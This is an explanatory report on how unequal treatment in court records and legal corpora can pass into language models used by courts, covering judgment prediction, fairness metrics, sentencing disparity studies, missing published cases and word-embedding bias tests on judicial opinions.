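# Bias in legal training data and unfair outcomes when courts use language models

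## Legal text, language models and their uses in court

Language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Courts in several countries now use them to search case law, translate documents, summarise files and help draft rulings. The models' training text includes past judgments, which record how courts have treated people, including unequal treatment of women and men and of racial or ethnic groups. A model can learn these patterns and repeat them. This may or may not affect a new ruling, because many steps separate it from the old judgments.

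### Legal corpora and how models use them

A legal corpus is a large collection of legal text that developers use to train or test a model. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known example, an English-language dataset of about 256 gigabytes assembled from 35 sources. It contains court opinions and filings, statutes, regulations, contracts, casebooks and government agency publications. Statutes set rules for everyone, whereas filings argue for one side and judgments describe particular people in the words of the judge who decided their case.

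Text from a corpus can affect a model's output by three routes. The main one is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model predicts text and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. Given the words "the court remanded the defendant in", a trained model assigns a high probability to "custody". If the corpus mentions custody more often after some kinds of name than after others, the model's probabilities will tend to differ too. Some developers pretrain on legal text alone, as Henderson and colleagues did with a model the size of BERT-large, an early Google language model. The large commercial models learn from general text, which can include published judgments. This makes testing harder because, as *Judge AI* (2026) points out, a model may already have processed a published case, including its outcome, before a researcher asks for a decision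 on it.

Fine-tuning trains a model further for a particular task on a smaller set of texts, such as a few thousand case descriptions paired with the courts' decisions. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, an analysis of court AI with recommendations for Ukraine, warns that a small or skewed set can fit the model to majority writing styles and common fact patterns at the expense of minority languages and rare claims.

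In retrieval, search software finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model itself. The software's ranking can introduce a skew, for example if it favours older or heavily cited courts. How a skew enters the system affects how hard it is to fix. A court can quickly delete a bad document from a retrieval database, but a pattern from pretraining is spread across the model's internal numbers and can't be removed from any single place.

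### Judicial uses, from search to recommendation

Some uses of language models in court affect the outcome more directly than others. Search usually has the least influence, since the judge still reads what the search returns. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a courtroom search tool that takes the user to a passage in a long document and gives no answer when it finds none. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples for the EU's AI Act, treats a tool that searches by keyword or general area of law as an ordinary search engine. But a system that analyses the facts of a case and picks the precedents that apply is "high-risk", a category that carries special duties under the Act.

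The New York state courts class translation with transcription as less sensitive than drafting, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The High Court of Kerala in India allows translation if it is verified but bars generative tools from decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Translation still carries risk. Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so a program that translates a Bengali witness statement into English has to choose between "he" and "she", and it may choose by stereotype.

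A summary has more influence because it leaves things out, and a judge who is short of time may never find out what was omitted. The European Commission makes roughly this distinction. It places software that transcribes a hearing outside the high-risk category, but that could change if the software also selects the key arguments for the judge.

When a language model drafts for a judge, it supplies the wording and often the reasoning. New York's policy lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to maintain in busy chambers, where the AI's draft may be the first full statement of who should win and why.

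The most direct use is to recommend a decision or a sentence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a modest version, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, that checks a case against fixed legal requirements and gives a human reviewer a recommendation with citations. A recommended prison term would have a stronger influence, because people's estimates drift towards the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. *Recital 61* of the AI Act allows AI to support judges but reserves the final decision for a human.

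Fewer judges report using AI for tasks closer to the decision itself. In a December 2025 survey of US federal judges with 112 responses, 30.0% reported using AI for legal research, 4.5% to inform decisions and 1.8% to make them (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). How close a task is to the decision is only a rough guide to its potential harm, because a search that misses the one helpful precedent can do more harm than a draft that the judge rewrites.

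### Legal judgment prediction

Much of the research on bias in legal models concerns legal judgment prediction, a task that few courts have adopted. It means predicting a court's decision, such as a win or a loss, a criminal charge, or a prison term, from the written facts of a case. The idea goes back to statistical work in the 1960s. Researchers favour the task because they can check predictions against what the court decided, and because some countries publish judgments in bulk. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), for example, collected more than 100,000 recent Chinese records in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*. According to *AR-BENCH* (2026), telling similar charges apart and predicting numbers such as prison terms remain difficult. Inaccurate predictions of prison terms make bias harder to study, since errors of several months can hide a gap of a few weeks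 between groups.

A deeper problem is that researchers usually take the facts of a case from the judgment, which a judge wrote after deciding, because they seldom have the papers that the parties filed before the hearing. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted a win, a loss or some other result. The team scored the models by macro-F1. For each type of result, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions that are right with the share of real instances it finds, and it averages these scores over the types. A perfect score is 1.

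The best model scored 0.623. Law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 0.51, and DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.54 when given five examples and 0.47 with none. The researchers then looked for phrases that give the result away, such as "claimant failed to". Out of 5,000 three-word phrases that the model used, they marked 200 as giveaways. A model trained on those 200 alone still scored 0.561. When they removed those phrases and trained again, the score fell only to 0.616.

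So the giveaways were enough for a good score, but not necessary. However, the list of 200 is rough. A language model compiled it, and a law professor agreed with its labels for 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is just part of the name of a common wage claim. The cleaning may well have missed subtler traces of the outcome.

A judge's account of the facts can introduce bias as well as inflate a model's scores. A judge who disbelieved a witness may describe her testimony less sympathetically, and a model given this description as the "facts" also receives the judge's view of her. If prejudice shaped that view, the model can reproduce the decision without having had a neutral account of the case.

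### The chain from court record to outcome

The path from an old case to a new ruling has six points on it:

court record → legal corpus → model → output → judge → outcome

Suppose a court's judges detained defendants from one neighbourhood more often than the law justified. The court's files record the detentions, but a language model's training data may not include them, because most cases end without a published opinion and developers choose which courts and years to include. If the data does include them, the model may learn to associate the neighbourhood with detention, or the cases may be too few among billions of words to affect it. A learned association may influence a bail recommendation but not a list of precedents. A judge who receives the recommendation may follow, change or ignore it, and an appeal court may reverse the result.

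Bias at one stage does not necessarily carry over to the next. Skewed wording in judgments, for example, does not by itself show that anyone received an unfair sentence. An unbiased corpus does not guarantee a fair outcome either, because bias can also enter at other stages. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* lists several, including when designers first frame the task and choose what counts as a good result, and when judges under time pressure accept a suggestion with one click. The process can also become a loop when courts publish text that a model helped to write and developers train the next model on it.

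### Disparity, bias and random inconsistency

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. If judges detain 50% of one group and 40% of another, the disparity is ten percentage points. Some or all of it may reflect facts that judges must weigh by law, such as missed court dates. Bias is a systematic shift in wording or outcome that follows from group membership and has no legal justification. To show bias, a researcher has to compare cases that are alike in every legally relevant respect, or run a counterfactual audit by changing one detail of a case, such as the defendant's gender, and comparing the model's outputs.

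Random inconsistency is variation in a model's output that is unrelated to the group a person belongs to. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of likely candidates, choosing the likelier ones more often, so the same case file can produce "detain" on one run and "release" on the next. This is unfair to the person who gets the harsher result, but it does not favour women over men or one ethnic group over another. Testers can distinguish it from bias by averaging over many runs, which reduces random inconsistency but not bias.

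An extra-legal factor is a fact about a case or its participants that the law says should not affect the outcome. Race is the usual example. Deleting such facts from a file is seldom enough, because proxies such as a name, an address or a dialect can reveal a person's group indirectly. The number of proxies in a corpus depends partly on national rules. US federal courts publish the names of criminal defendants but redact their addresses, as Henderson and colleagues report, while German courts remove all identifying details from judgments. Even after redaction, an employer or a school may remain in the text.

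### Two measures of group fairness

Researchers often use two measures to quantify how differently a model treats two groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in how often the model gives a particular decision, regardless of whether the decisions were right. The equalized odds difference takes correctness into account. It is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the true-positive rate (the share who receive the decision among those who should) and the other in the false-positive rate (the share who receive it among those who should not).

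Suppose a model reads bail files and flags defendants for detention. Groups A and B have 100 defendants each, and the model's output counts as correct when it matches the judge's decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained by judges | 40 | 50 |
| Flagged, among those detained | 32 of 40 | 45 of 50 |
| Flagged, among those released | 8 of 60 | 10 of 50 |
| All flagged | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
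| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The model flags 40% of group A and 55% of group B, so the demographic parity difference is 0.15. The true-positive rates differ by 0.10 and the false-positive rates by about 0.07, so the equalized odds difference is 0.10. The groups are small, so these differences could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for the gap in true-positive rates runs from about −0.05 to 0.25, so a careful tester would ask for more cases before calling the model unequal on that measure.

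The example's other weakness is that its "true" labels are themselves judges' decisions, and more data would not fix this. A model that copied the judges perfectly would have an equalized odds difference of zero, the best possible score, while detaining 40% of group A and 50% of group B, as they did. But if ten of the 50 detentions in group B had no legal justification and every other decision was correct, the model would have wrongly detained 10 of the 60 people in group B who should have gone free, and nobody in group A. Measured against corrected labels, the same outputs would have an equalized odds difference of 0.17.

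## How unequal treatment enters court records and legal datasets

The bail example assumed that someone knew which detentions had no legal justification. Legal datasets almost never include this information, so before analysing a dataset's wording, a developer or tester has to check whether the recorded outcomes were unequal, which cases are missing, whether the records identify the groups of interest, and whose version of the law and the facts they contain.

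### Unequal sentences as training labels

In legal judgment prediction, each past decision serves as a label, the answer the model is trained to predict. If courts gave one group longer sentences for the same conduct, the labels contain that difference. A model can then reduce its training error by reproducing the difference, as long as the case description reveals the group directly or through a proxy.

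Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, measured the gap between Black and white men's sentences by linking the records of four US agencies. They followed 36,659 men, all US citizens, from arrest to sentence in cases that reached federal prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. Black men's sentences averaged 65 months and white men's 38, counting anyone who avoided prison as zero. The 27-month gap shrank to about 15 months when they compared men arrested for similar offences, to 10 when they also adjusted for criminal history, and to 7 when they added age, education and court district. Using their preferred method, which compares sentences at several points from short to long, they estimated the remaining difference at about 9%. In a broader sample that included drug cases, it was nearly 13%.

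Most of the raw gap was associated with differences in offences, criminal records and location, so it does not prove bias by itself. Researchers can adjust only for the facts they have, and a missing fact distorts the result by roughly its effect on the sentence multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. Suppose that using a weapon adds 20 months to a sentence and that the dataset does not record weapons. If 30% of group B's cases and 20% of group A's involve a weapon, B's average sentence will be two months longer (20 × 0.10) without any bias. If the percentages were reversed, the omission would hide two months of real bias.

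Rehavi and Starr could test for this in about half of their cases, where they had a written description of the arrest. Adjusting for mentions of guns, child victims and similar details left the racial gap almost unchanged. They could not rule out other unrecorded differences.

Adjusting for too much can also mislead. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum, a prison term that the judge can't go below, were 1.75 times as high for Black men as for comparable white men. Adjusting for whether a mandatory minimum applied at sentencing reduced the gap at the median to 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the inequality arose earlier, when prosecutors chose the charges, so an analyst who treats the final charge as a neutral fact could conclude that the courts treated both groups almost alike. A model trained on the same data would also use the charge without accounting for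 unequal treatment in how prosecutors chose it.

Random assignment of judges can help researchers detect bias even when court records omit relevant facts. *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making* studies criminal appeals in Kenya, where judges are assigned at random, subject to certain conditions. Appeals heard by a judge of the appellant's own ethnic group should therefore resemble other appeals, even in unrecorded facts. Judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant appeals from members of their own ethnic group. This method requires a dataset that identifies the judge, which developers should consider before deleting judges' names.

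Studies of sentencing in China have found disparities both against and in favour of ethnic minorities. *Ethnic Discrimination in Criminal Sentencing in China* (Hou and Truex, 2022) found that minority defendants in Yunnan province received sentences about 2.1 to 7.5 months longer than Han defendants for similar drug crimes. Across all provinces, the bias was largest against groups heavily involved in the drug trade. *Ethnic Bias in the Chinese Local Courts?*, a report of a talk from the Center for the Study of Contemporary China, describes an earlier stage of the research, which suggested that drug sentences were harsher for minorities in Yunnan and Guangxi, equal in Guangdong and more lenient in Sichuan. *Ethnic Disparity in Chinese Theft Sentencing* (Peng and Cheng, 2022) argues that judges tend to favour minorities in theft cases to keep them compliant. These differences could cancel out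 in a national average, so testers should calculate gaps separately by province and offence.

Household registration, or *hukou*, is another source of unequal sentences. It ties Chinese residents to a place and classes them as rural or urban. *Hukou Status and Sentencing in the Wake of Internal Migration* (Kuang and Jiang, 2018) found that courts were more likely to imprison rural migrants to cities than urban defendants, especially in areas with many migrants. *Constraint and Inclusion* (Wang and Hu, 2026) analyzed more than 160,000 judgments from 2020 and 2021 and found that migrants received longer sentences than locals, after adjusting for case facts and differences between jurisdictions.

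Part of the reason may be practical. The human rights group Dui Hua, in *Some Thoughts on China's Hukou System* (2010), translated a newspaper report on 60 minor criminal cases in Beijing. Of the 30 defendants registered in the city, 27 received suspended sentences, compared with 5 of the 30 registered elsewhere. The newspaper linked the gap to the difficulty of supervising people away from their registered home. The sample is tiny and the figures are not adjusted for differences between the cases, but they illustrate how a model trained on such judgments could keep recommending prison for outsiders after the courts had solved the supervision problem.

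### Cases that never reach the dataset

Rehavi and Starr report that about 97% of US federal convictions come from guilty pleas. A plea usually leaves behind a negotiated agreement instead of a reasoned judgment, and a settlement in a civil case may leave no ruling at all. Courts also seal some files and leave many opinions unpublished. A corpus of published opinions therefore overrepresents disputes that people chose to fight.

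Missing cases can create a gap in the data between groups that the courts treated identically. Suppose judges detained 300 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B. The courts published half of the detentions in both groups, but they published half of the releases in group A and only a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, all cases | 300 | 300 |
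| Released, all cases | 700 | 700 |
| True detention rate | 30% | 30% |
| Detained, published | 150 | 150 |
| Released, published | 350 | 175 |
| Published detention rate | 30% | 46% |

A gap of 16 points in 825 published cases is far too large to be due to chance, and collecting more cases under the same publication rules would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The distortion is easiest to calculate in odds, meaning detentions divided by releases. The published odds equal the true odds multiplied by the publication rate for detentions and divided by the publication rate for releases. For group B, the published odds are 3/7 × 0.50/0.25, or 6/7, which is a detention rate of 46%.

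By the same formula, if the courts published a tenth of group B's cases regardless of outcome, its published detention rate would still be about 30%, though less precise. A false gap like this one appears when publication depends on the outcome and does so differently for each group. A tester who knows the publication rates can correct for it by weighting each published case. Here, each published detention in group B would count as two cases and each published release as four, which restores the original 300 detentions and 700 releases.

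China has some of the best evidence on the size of publication gaps, because its courts number their cases in order. Since 2014 the Supreme People's Court has required courts to upload most decisions to the website China Judgments Online. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe how researchers estimate what is missing with a method statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. In its simplest form, the estimated total is the highest number seen, plus that number divided by how many items were seen, minus one. If the highest case number online is 500 and 200 judgments are available, the court handled about 500 + 500/200 − 1, or roughly 502 cases, and about 40% are public. In a check against 110 known totals, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

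By these estimates, courts published about 68% of criminal cases between 2013 and 2018, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. The shares were often much lower in Xinjiang and Tibet, which have large ethnic minority populations, so a national corpus may contain too few cases from the regions that matter most when testing for ethnic bias.

Publication then fell sharply, from 19.2 million rulings put online in 2020 to about 5.1 million in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). A researcher roughly estimated in the South China Morning Post that 76% of criminal judgments from 2018 were online, but only 8% of those from 2022. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024, though Wu and Yang say it is unclear whether the recovery is even across regions and types of case. Beijing's order also covers case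 numbers, which the estimates depend on and some courts had been removing.

Courts have also deleted judgments after publishing them. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, found that a few sensitive cases could lead officials to remove every case involving that type of crime, most of them routine. Two teams that download the same database a year apart may therefore train on different sets of crimes, so a dataset's documentation should include the download date.

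Access rules leave gaps in US data as well. For *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) requested police reports in all 50 states and obtained 4,879 from 42 of them. The other eight states prohibited releasing such records.

None of these figures shows whether publication depends on both group and outcome, the pattern that created the false gap in the example. Outside researchers can seldom check this, but a court can draw a random sample from its complete files, published or not, and compare publication rates for each combination of group and outcome.

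### Missing demographic labels

A tester can't calculate either of the two fairness measures without knowing which group each person belongs to. Many records omit this information or use categories that don't fit the question. The arrest data that Rehavi and Starr used had no category for Hispanic ethnicity. Sentencing records supplied ethnicity for some of the men listed as white, and about 16% of those men were Hispanic. Walia and colleagues needed reports that stated the race of a single arrested person, and only 1,445 of their 4,879 reports qualified. The race stated in a police report may also differ from how the person identifies.

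Adding the missing labels takes a lot of work. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40 legal experts annotated the 15,919 Chinese legal documents in the LEEC dataset, using 155 labels that include the defendant's sex, ethnicity, age and education. For each label, an expert recorded the value and a "trigger sentence", the passage that supports it. For example, a passage describing the defendant as a woman who left school at 15 would support the labels for sex and education. Anyone who doubts a label can check the passage instead of rereading the whole judgment.

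Annotators can only label what the judgment mentions. Hu and colleagues, who used LEEC to build a fairness test called JudiFair, had to add attributes that judgments rarely record, such as sexual orientation. Researchers can use these invented details to test how a model reacts, but not to learn how courts treated real people.

Researchers can also infer a label from other information, as Wang and Hu did when they classified defendants as migrants if their registered home differed from the place of the crime. This is practical for 160,000 judgments, but it will misclassify some people, such as a local resident who commits a crime on a trip. Random errors usually make a gap look smaller. For example, if courts imprison 40% of locals and 60% of migrants, the two groups are equal in size, and a tenth of each is mislabeled, the measured rates will be 42% and 58%, so a true gap of 20 points appears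 as 16. Errors that depend on the outcome can make the gap look larger or smaller, as could happen if clerks record ethnicity more carefully in serious cases.

A tester can calculate how much missing information could matter. Rehavi and Starr lacked criminal histories for about 10% of the men. They first filled each blank with the history of a similar man of the same race. They then tested the two extremes. Among the men with missing data, they gave all the Black men the longest possible history and all the white men the shortest, and then did the reverse. The estimated gap ranged from 5% to 11%, so the missing histories could not account for all of it.

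### Old laws and negotiated facts

Judgments stay in the record after the laws they applied are repealed. In *People v. Hall* (1854), the California Supreme Court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against a white defendant, and the opinion remains in the published reports. More recent examples are less obvious. In 2010, Congress reduced the difference between sentences for crack and powder cocaine, and the change, applied retroactively, shortened the sentences of 7,381 people. In 2012, California voters narrowed the state's "three strikes" law. Before then, people with two earlier serious or violent convictions could receive life sentences for almost any crime.

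The original judgments still contain sentences imposed under old rules. If a model receives the facts and the sentence without the date, nothing in its input indicates that a court would decide differently today. Developers should therefore store the date and the version of the law with each case, and mark or exclude cases decided under rules that no longer apply. Researchers need these cases to study historical discrimination, but they are mostly unnecessary for training a tool for current sentencing.

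The recorded facts can also reflect the result someone wanted. The previous section described this problem in judges' accounts, but it begins earlier, with police and prosecutors. Rehavi and Starr give the example of a gun found in the car that took a defendant to a burglary. A prosecutor can allege that the defendant carried a firearm during a violent crime, which adds at least five years to the sentence, or can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. If prosecutors made the lenient choice more often for white defendants, the record would show Black defendants committing armed crimes more often than white defendants, even if both groups had done the same things.

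Plea bargaining reinforces this, because the two sides often agree on a version of the facts and most federal judges report that they typically accept it. Police can also shape the record by listing additional or more serious offences for some suspects. If they did so for Black suspects, the 9% gap would probably be an underestimate, because Rehavi and Starr used the arrest offence as their starting point. Comparing the judgment with the arrest report and the original charge can reveal where the account changed, but this isn't possible with a dataset that contains only judgments.

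### Disparity statistics from California prison records

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to prove intentional discrimination in their own cases. Under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, defendants can also use statistical evidence that prosecutors or courts in a county treated people of their race more harshly than others in a similar situation.

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform that helps lawyers produce statistical evidence of unequal sentencing from the records of about 95,000 people in California's prisons. A lawyer first selects comparable cases, such as robberies with an added penalty for a firearm in Contra Costa County. Ordinary code then compares two ethnic groups. It calculates the ratio of their odds of receiving a given sentence and the ratio of their probabilities,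 and tests whether chance could explain the difference. The language model GPT-5-mini only writes the report. Komarla divided the work this way because general-purpose models had made frequent errors in statistical calculations.

A gap between groups can look larger when a report compares odds instead of probabilities. In the publication example above, group B's published odds of detention are 2.0 times group A's, while its published probability is about 1.5 times as high. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the gap.

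Human graders with training in statistics gave 30 of the model's reports an average score of 0.76 out of 1. The reports never blamed a disparity on a group's inherent criminality, but they scored only about 0.6 on whether the samples were large enough.

Another kind of error is to calculate a disparity correctly but misread its direction, which can happen when nobody checks what a category means. For example, a sample report finds that Hispanic prisoners were more likely than white prisoners to have the sentence type "DSL" and describes this as a disparity that "disfavors Hispanic individuals". DSL appears to mean a determinate (fixed-term) sentence. The other types in the dataset include second-strike, third-strike and life sentences, which are generally harsher, so the result may mean that Hispanic prisoners fared better.

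The records also omit much of what a claim may need, including people who were never convicted or who avoided prison, and the charging data is scattered across county agencies. Leaving out people who avoided prison can even make a disparity appear reversed. Suppose there are 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and each group has 50 serious cases and 50 minor ones. If judges sentence everyone in the serious cases to 60 months in prison, but in the minor cases give Black defendants 12 months and white defendants probation, the prison records will show an average sentence of 36 months for Black prisoners and 60 for white prisoners.

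The law does not specify which factors make two cases similar, so lawyers can quickly try one definition after another. This helps them answer a judge's objections, but it also makes false findings more likely. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 20 independent comparisons will produce one false positive on average when no disparity exists. Lawyers who report only the comparison that showed a disparity would give the court a misleading picture.

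Few courts have had to weigh such evidence so far. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had held a hearing and ruled on the merits of a statistical claim. In two of them, the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.

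## Measuring gender and racial bias in the wording of judgments

Unequal treatment can show in the wording of a judgment as well as in its outcome. A judge may praise a father for childcare but not a mother who does the same, or dwell on a woman's sex life in a case about fraud. Nobody can read millions of judgments for such passages, so researchers mostly measure how closely words for a group are associated with words for a trait, a role or a result. The calculations are simple, but interpreting them is harder because women and men, and members of different racial groups, come to court in different kinds of cases.

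### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it appears. Word2vec, a widely used program for making embeddings, starts by giving each word random numbers, then goes through the corpus and adjusts them to better predict each word's neighbours. "Plaintiff" and "claimant" have similar neighbours, so they end up with similar numbers. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, gave each word 300 numbers and counted up to ten words on either side as its neighbours.

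To compare two words, researchers treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. If each word has only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the words are close. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, so the words are unrelated. Arrows that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

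Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, called an embedding, so "sentence" has the same embedding whether it means a prison term or a string of words. BERT and later language models compute new numbers each time a word appears, based on its context. Bias in word2vec embeddings trained on judgments is therefore evidence about the wording of those judgments, but only weak evidence of what a newer model would learn from them.

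### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. WEAT uses two lists of words for groups (X and Y) and two for attributes (A and B). For each group word w, the tester calculates how much closer it is to the words in A than to those in B:

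s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size, d, then compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose X is "he" and "man", Y is "she" and "woman", A is two career words and B is two family words, with these invented similarities:

| | salary | office | marriage | children | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
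| he | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| man | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| woman | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

For "he", s is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The average s is 0.15 for the male words and −0.05 for the female words, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.11, so d is about 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

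A d of 1.8 means the two groups separate cleanly, but the gap between them can still be small. If every similarity in the table were a tenth as large, the difference would shrink to 0.02 and d would still be 1.8, so a tester should report the raw difference as well. Four words are also too few to rule out chance. There are only six ways to assign them to X and Y in pairs, so even if the actual assignment gives the largest difference, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) can't be lower than 1/6.

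### Everyday word lists in legal text

Matthews and colleagues report that Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) used methods based on WEAT and found racial bias in embeddings of US state and federal appellate opinions. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar et al., 2023) covered more than 6 million US cases from 1860 to 2009 and found that, in nearly all regions and periods, traditionally Black names were closer to unpleasant words and traditionally white names to pleasant ones.

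Results like these are hard to interpret because the standard word lists come from research on everyday language. The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include "murder", "assault", "divorce" and "jail", which in a judgment often describe the subject of the case. If Black names occur more often in criminal cases, they will be closer to "assault" even if the judges write respectfully. Judges also have their own ways of expressing approval and disapproval, and are more likely to call an argument "meritless" than "rotten".

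The original test also identifies groups by first names, which is a problem because an opinion typically gives a party's full name once and then switches to the surname or a pronoun. Matthews and colleagues cite a passage in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that introduces Gerald Bostock and then calls him "Mr. Bostock" and "he". Opinions do tend to give judges' full names, and historically women received only 12.3% of appointments to the main federal courts. A test that uses first names may therefore reflect who the judges were rather than how they wrote about the parties.

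The choice of word list can even reverse the result. In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) trained embeddings on 6.7 million US state court decisions and tested whether employment words were closer to men or women. The employment list came from Caliskan and colleagues, and the gender list came from *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), which compared embeddings of general texts with census data. Employment words were slightly closer to men (−0.03), but when the test used only some of the words, they were slightly closer to women (0.013). These scores are differences in average similarity, so they aren't comparable with d. Part of the problem is that the gender list contains family words such as "mother", "daughter" and "uncle", which are likely to be far from employment words for reasons that have little to do with gender.

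### Word lists taken from the judgments

Baker Gillis proposes deriving the word lists from the corpus. A program uses pronouns and first names to sort sentences into those about men and those about women, then gives each word a weighted log-odds ratio. This score compares how common the word is in the two sets and discounts rare words. If "office" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in sentences about men and 10 of every 10,000 in sentences about women, its odds are about twice as high for men. A word that occurs twice in one set and once in the other may have the same ratio, but it scores close to zero because three occurrences are too little evidence.

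Apart from pronouns and legal terms, the most male word in the corpus was "office" and the most female was "husband". Baker Gillis grouped the 250 most skewed words on each side by theme. Every employment word came from the male side and every family word from the female side. Legal terms such as "defendant", "witness" and "trial" also leaned male, and no legal terms leaned female.

With these lists, the employment score was −0.19 and the family score was 0.22. For comparison, Baker Gillis scored the 20,000 most frequent words in the corpus, which averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.074. The two themes are therefore about 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the average, while the standard employment list was well under one standard deviation away. In another version, a clustering program grouped the skewed words without human help. Of the 17 groups it produced with at least five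 words, 16 had clearly gendered scores. The groups included themes that Baker Gillis had not thought to look for, such as demeaning sexual words for women and words about violence for men.

The new lists are more consistent partly because of how Baker Gillis built them. She selected words because they occurred more often with one gender, then found that they were closer to that gender in the same corpus. Employment words that were neutral or leaned female could not enter the list. The method is good for discovering which words are gendered, but it overstates how gendered a whole theme is. To measure that, a tester would need a list of employment words chosen without looking at their gender scores, such as the job titles in a census.

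Baker Gillis also repeated the analysis for each five-year period of the last century. Employment words were more closely associated with men until about 1980 and have been roughly neutral since. The decline in this association followed women's entry into the workforce, with an R² of 0.88, meaning that a linear relationship between the two accounts for 88% of the variation in the score. Any two things that change steadily over a century will correlate strongly, so this doesn't establish a cause. But it suggests that the score partly measures facts. As more women had jobs, more cases concerned women's jobs, and the wording would have changed even if judges' attitudes had not.

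### Word lists adapted to legal language

Matthews and colleagues, who worked at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, kept the WEAT formula but replaced its word lists. Their corpus held more than 12 million US opinions, the oldest from 1650. To identify race, they used surnames for which at least 90% of bearers in the 2010 census belonged to one racial group. They treated phrases such as "State of Washington" as single words, so that place names would not be counted as surnames, and dropped the 20% of surnames whose contexts least resembled those of other surnames.

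For the attributes, they wrote a list of outcome words, such as "granted" and "denied", and built a list of approving and disapproving legal words from a few examples. They added the embeddings of ten approving words, such as "correct" and "faithful", subtracted those of ten disapproving words, such as "erroneous", and searched for the words closest to the result. They removed "manly" and "gentlemanly" from the approving list by hand because these words would have skewed the results of a gender test.

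The results for gender show how much the lists matter. A positive effect size means that men are closer to the favourable words.

| Words for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Approving or disapproving (legal) | Granted or denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and common nouns | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| First names from the original WEAT | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

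Two of the three lists favoured women on the everyday test, but all three favoured men on the outcome test. A developer who ran only the everyday test could conclude that the corpus slightly favoured women and miss their association with losing. The results for race also depended on the test. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also much closer to disapproving legal words. For Hispanic surnames, the everyday test showed only a small disadvantage, while both legal tests showed a large one.

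The legal word lists also have flaws. The "granted" list includes "affirmed", but a defendant who appeals against a conviction loses when the court affirms it. The approving list is mostly words about people's character, such as "honorable" and "courteous", while the disapproving list is mostly words about arguments, such as "frivolous" and "unsupported". A group whose members mostly appear as parties making arguments will therefore be closer to the disapproving words than a group that includes many of the judges and lawyers whom opinions praise. Some groups also have little data. The requirement of 300 opinions per surname was reduced to 30 for Native American surnames, and still only 46 met it, partly because the publisher's collection includes few tribal courts.

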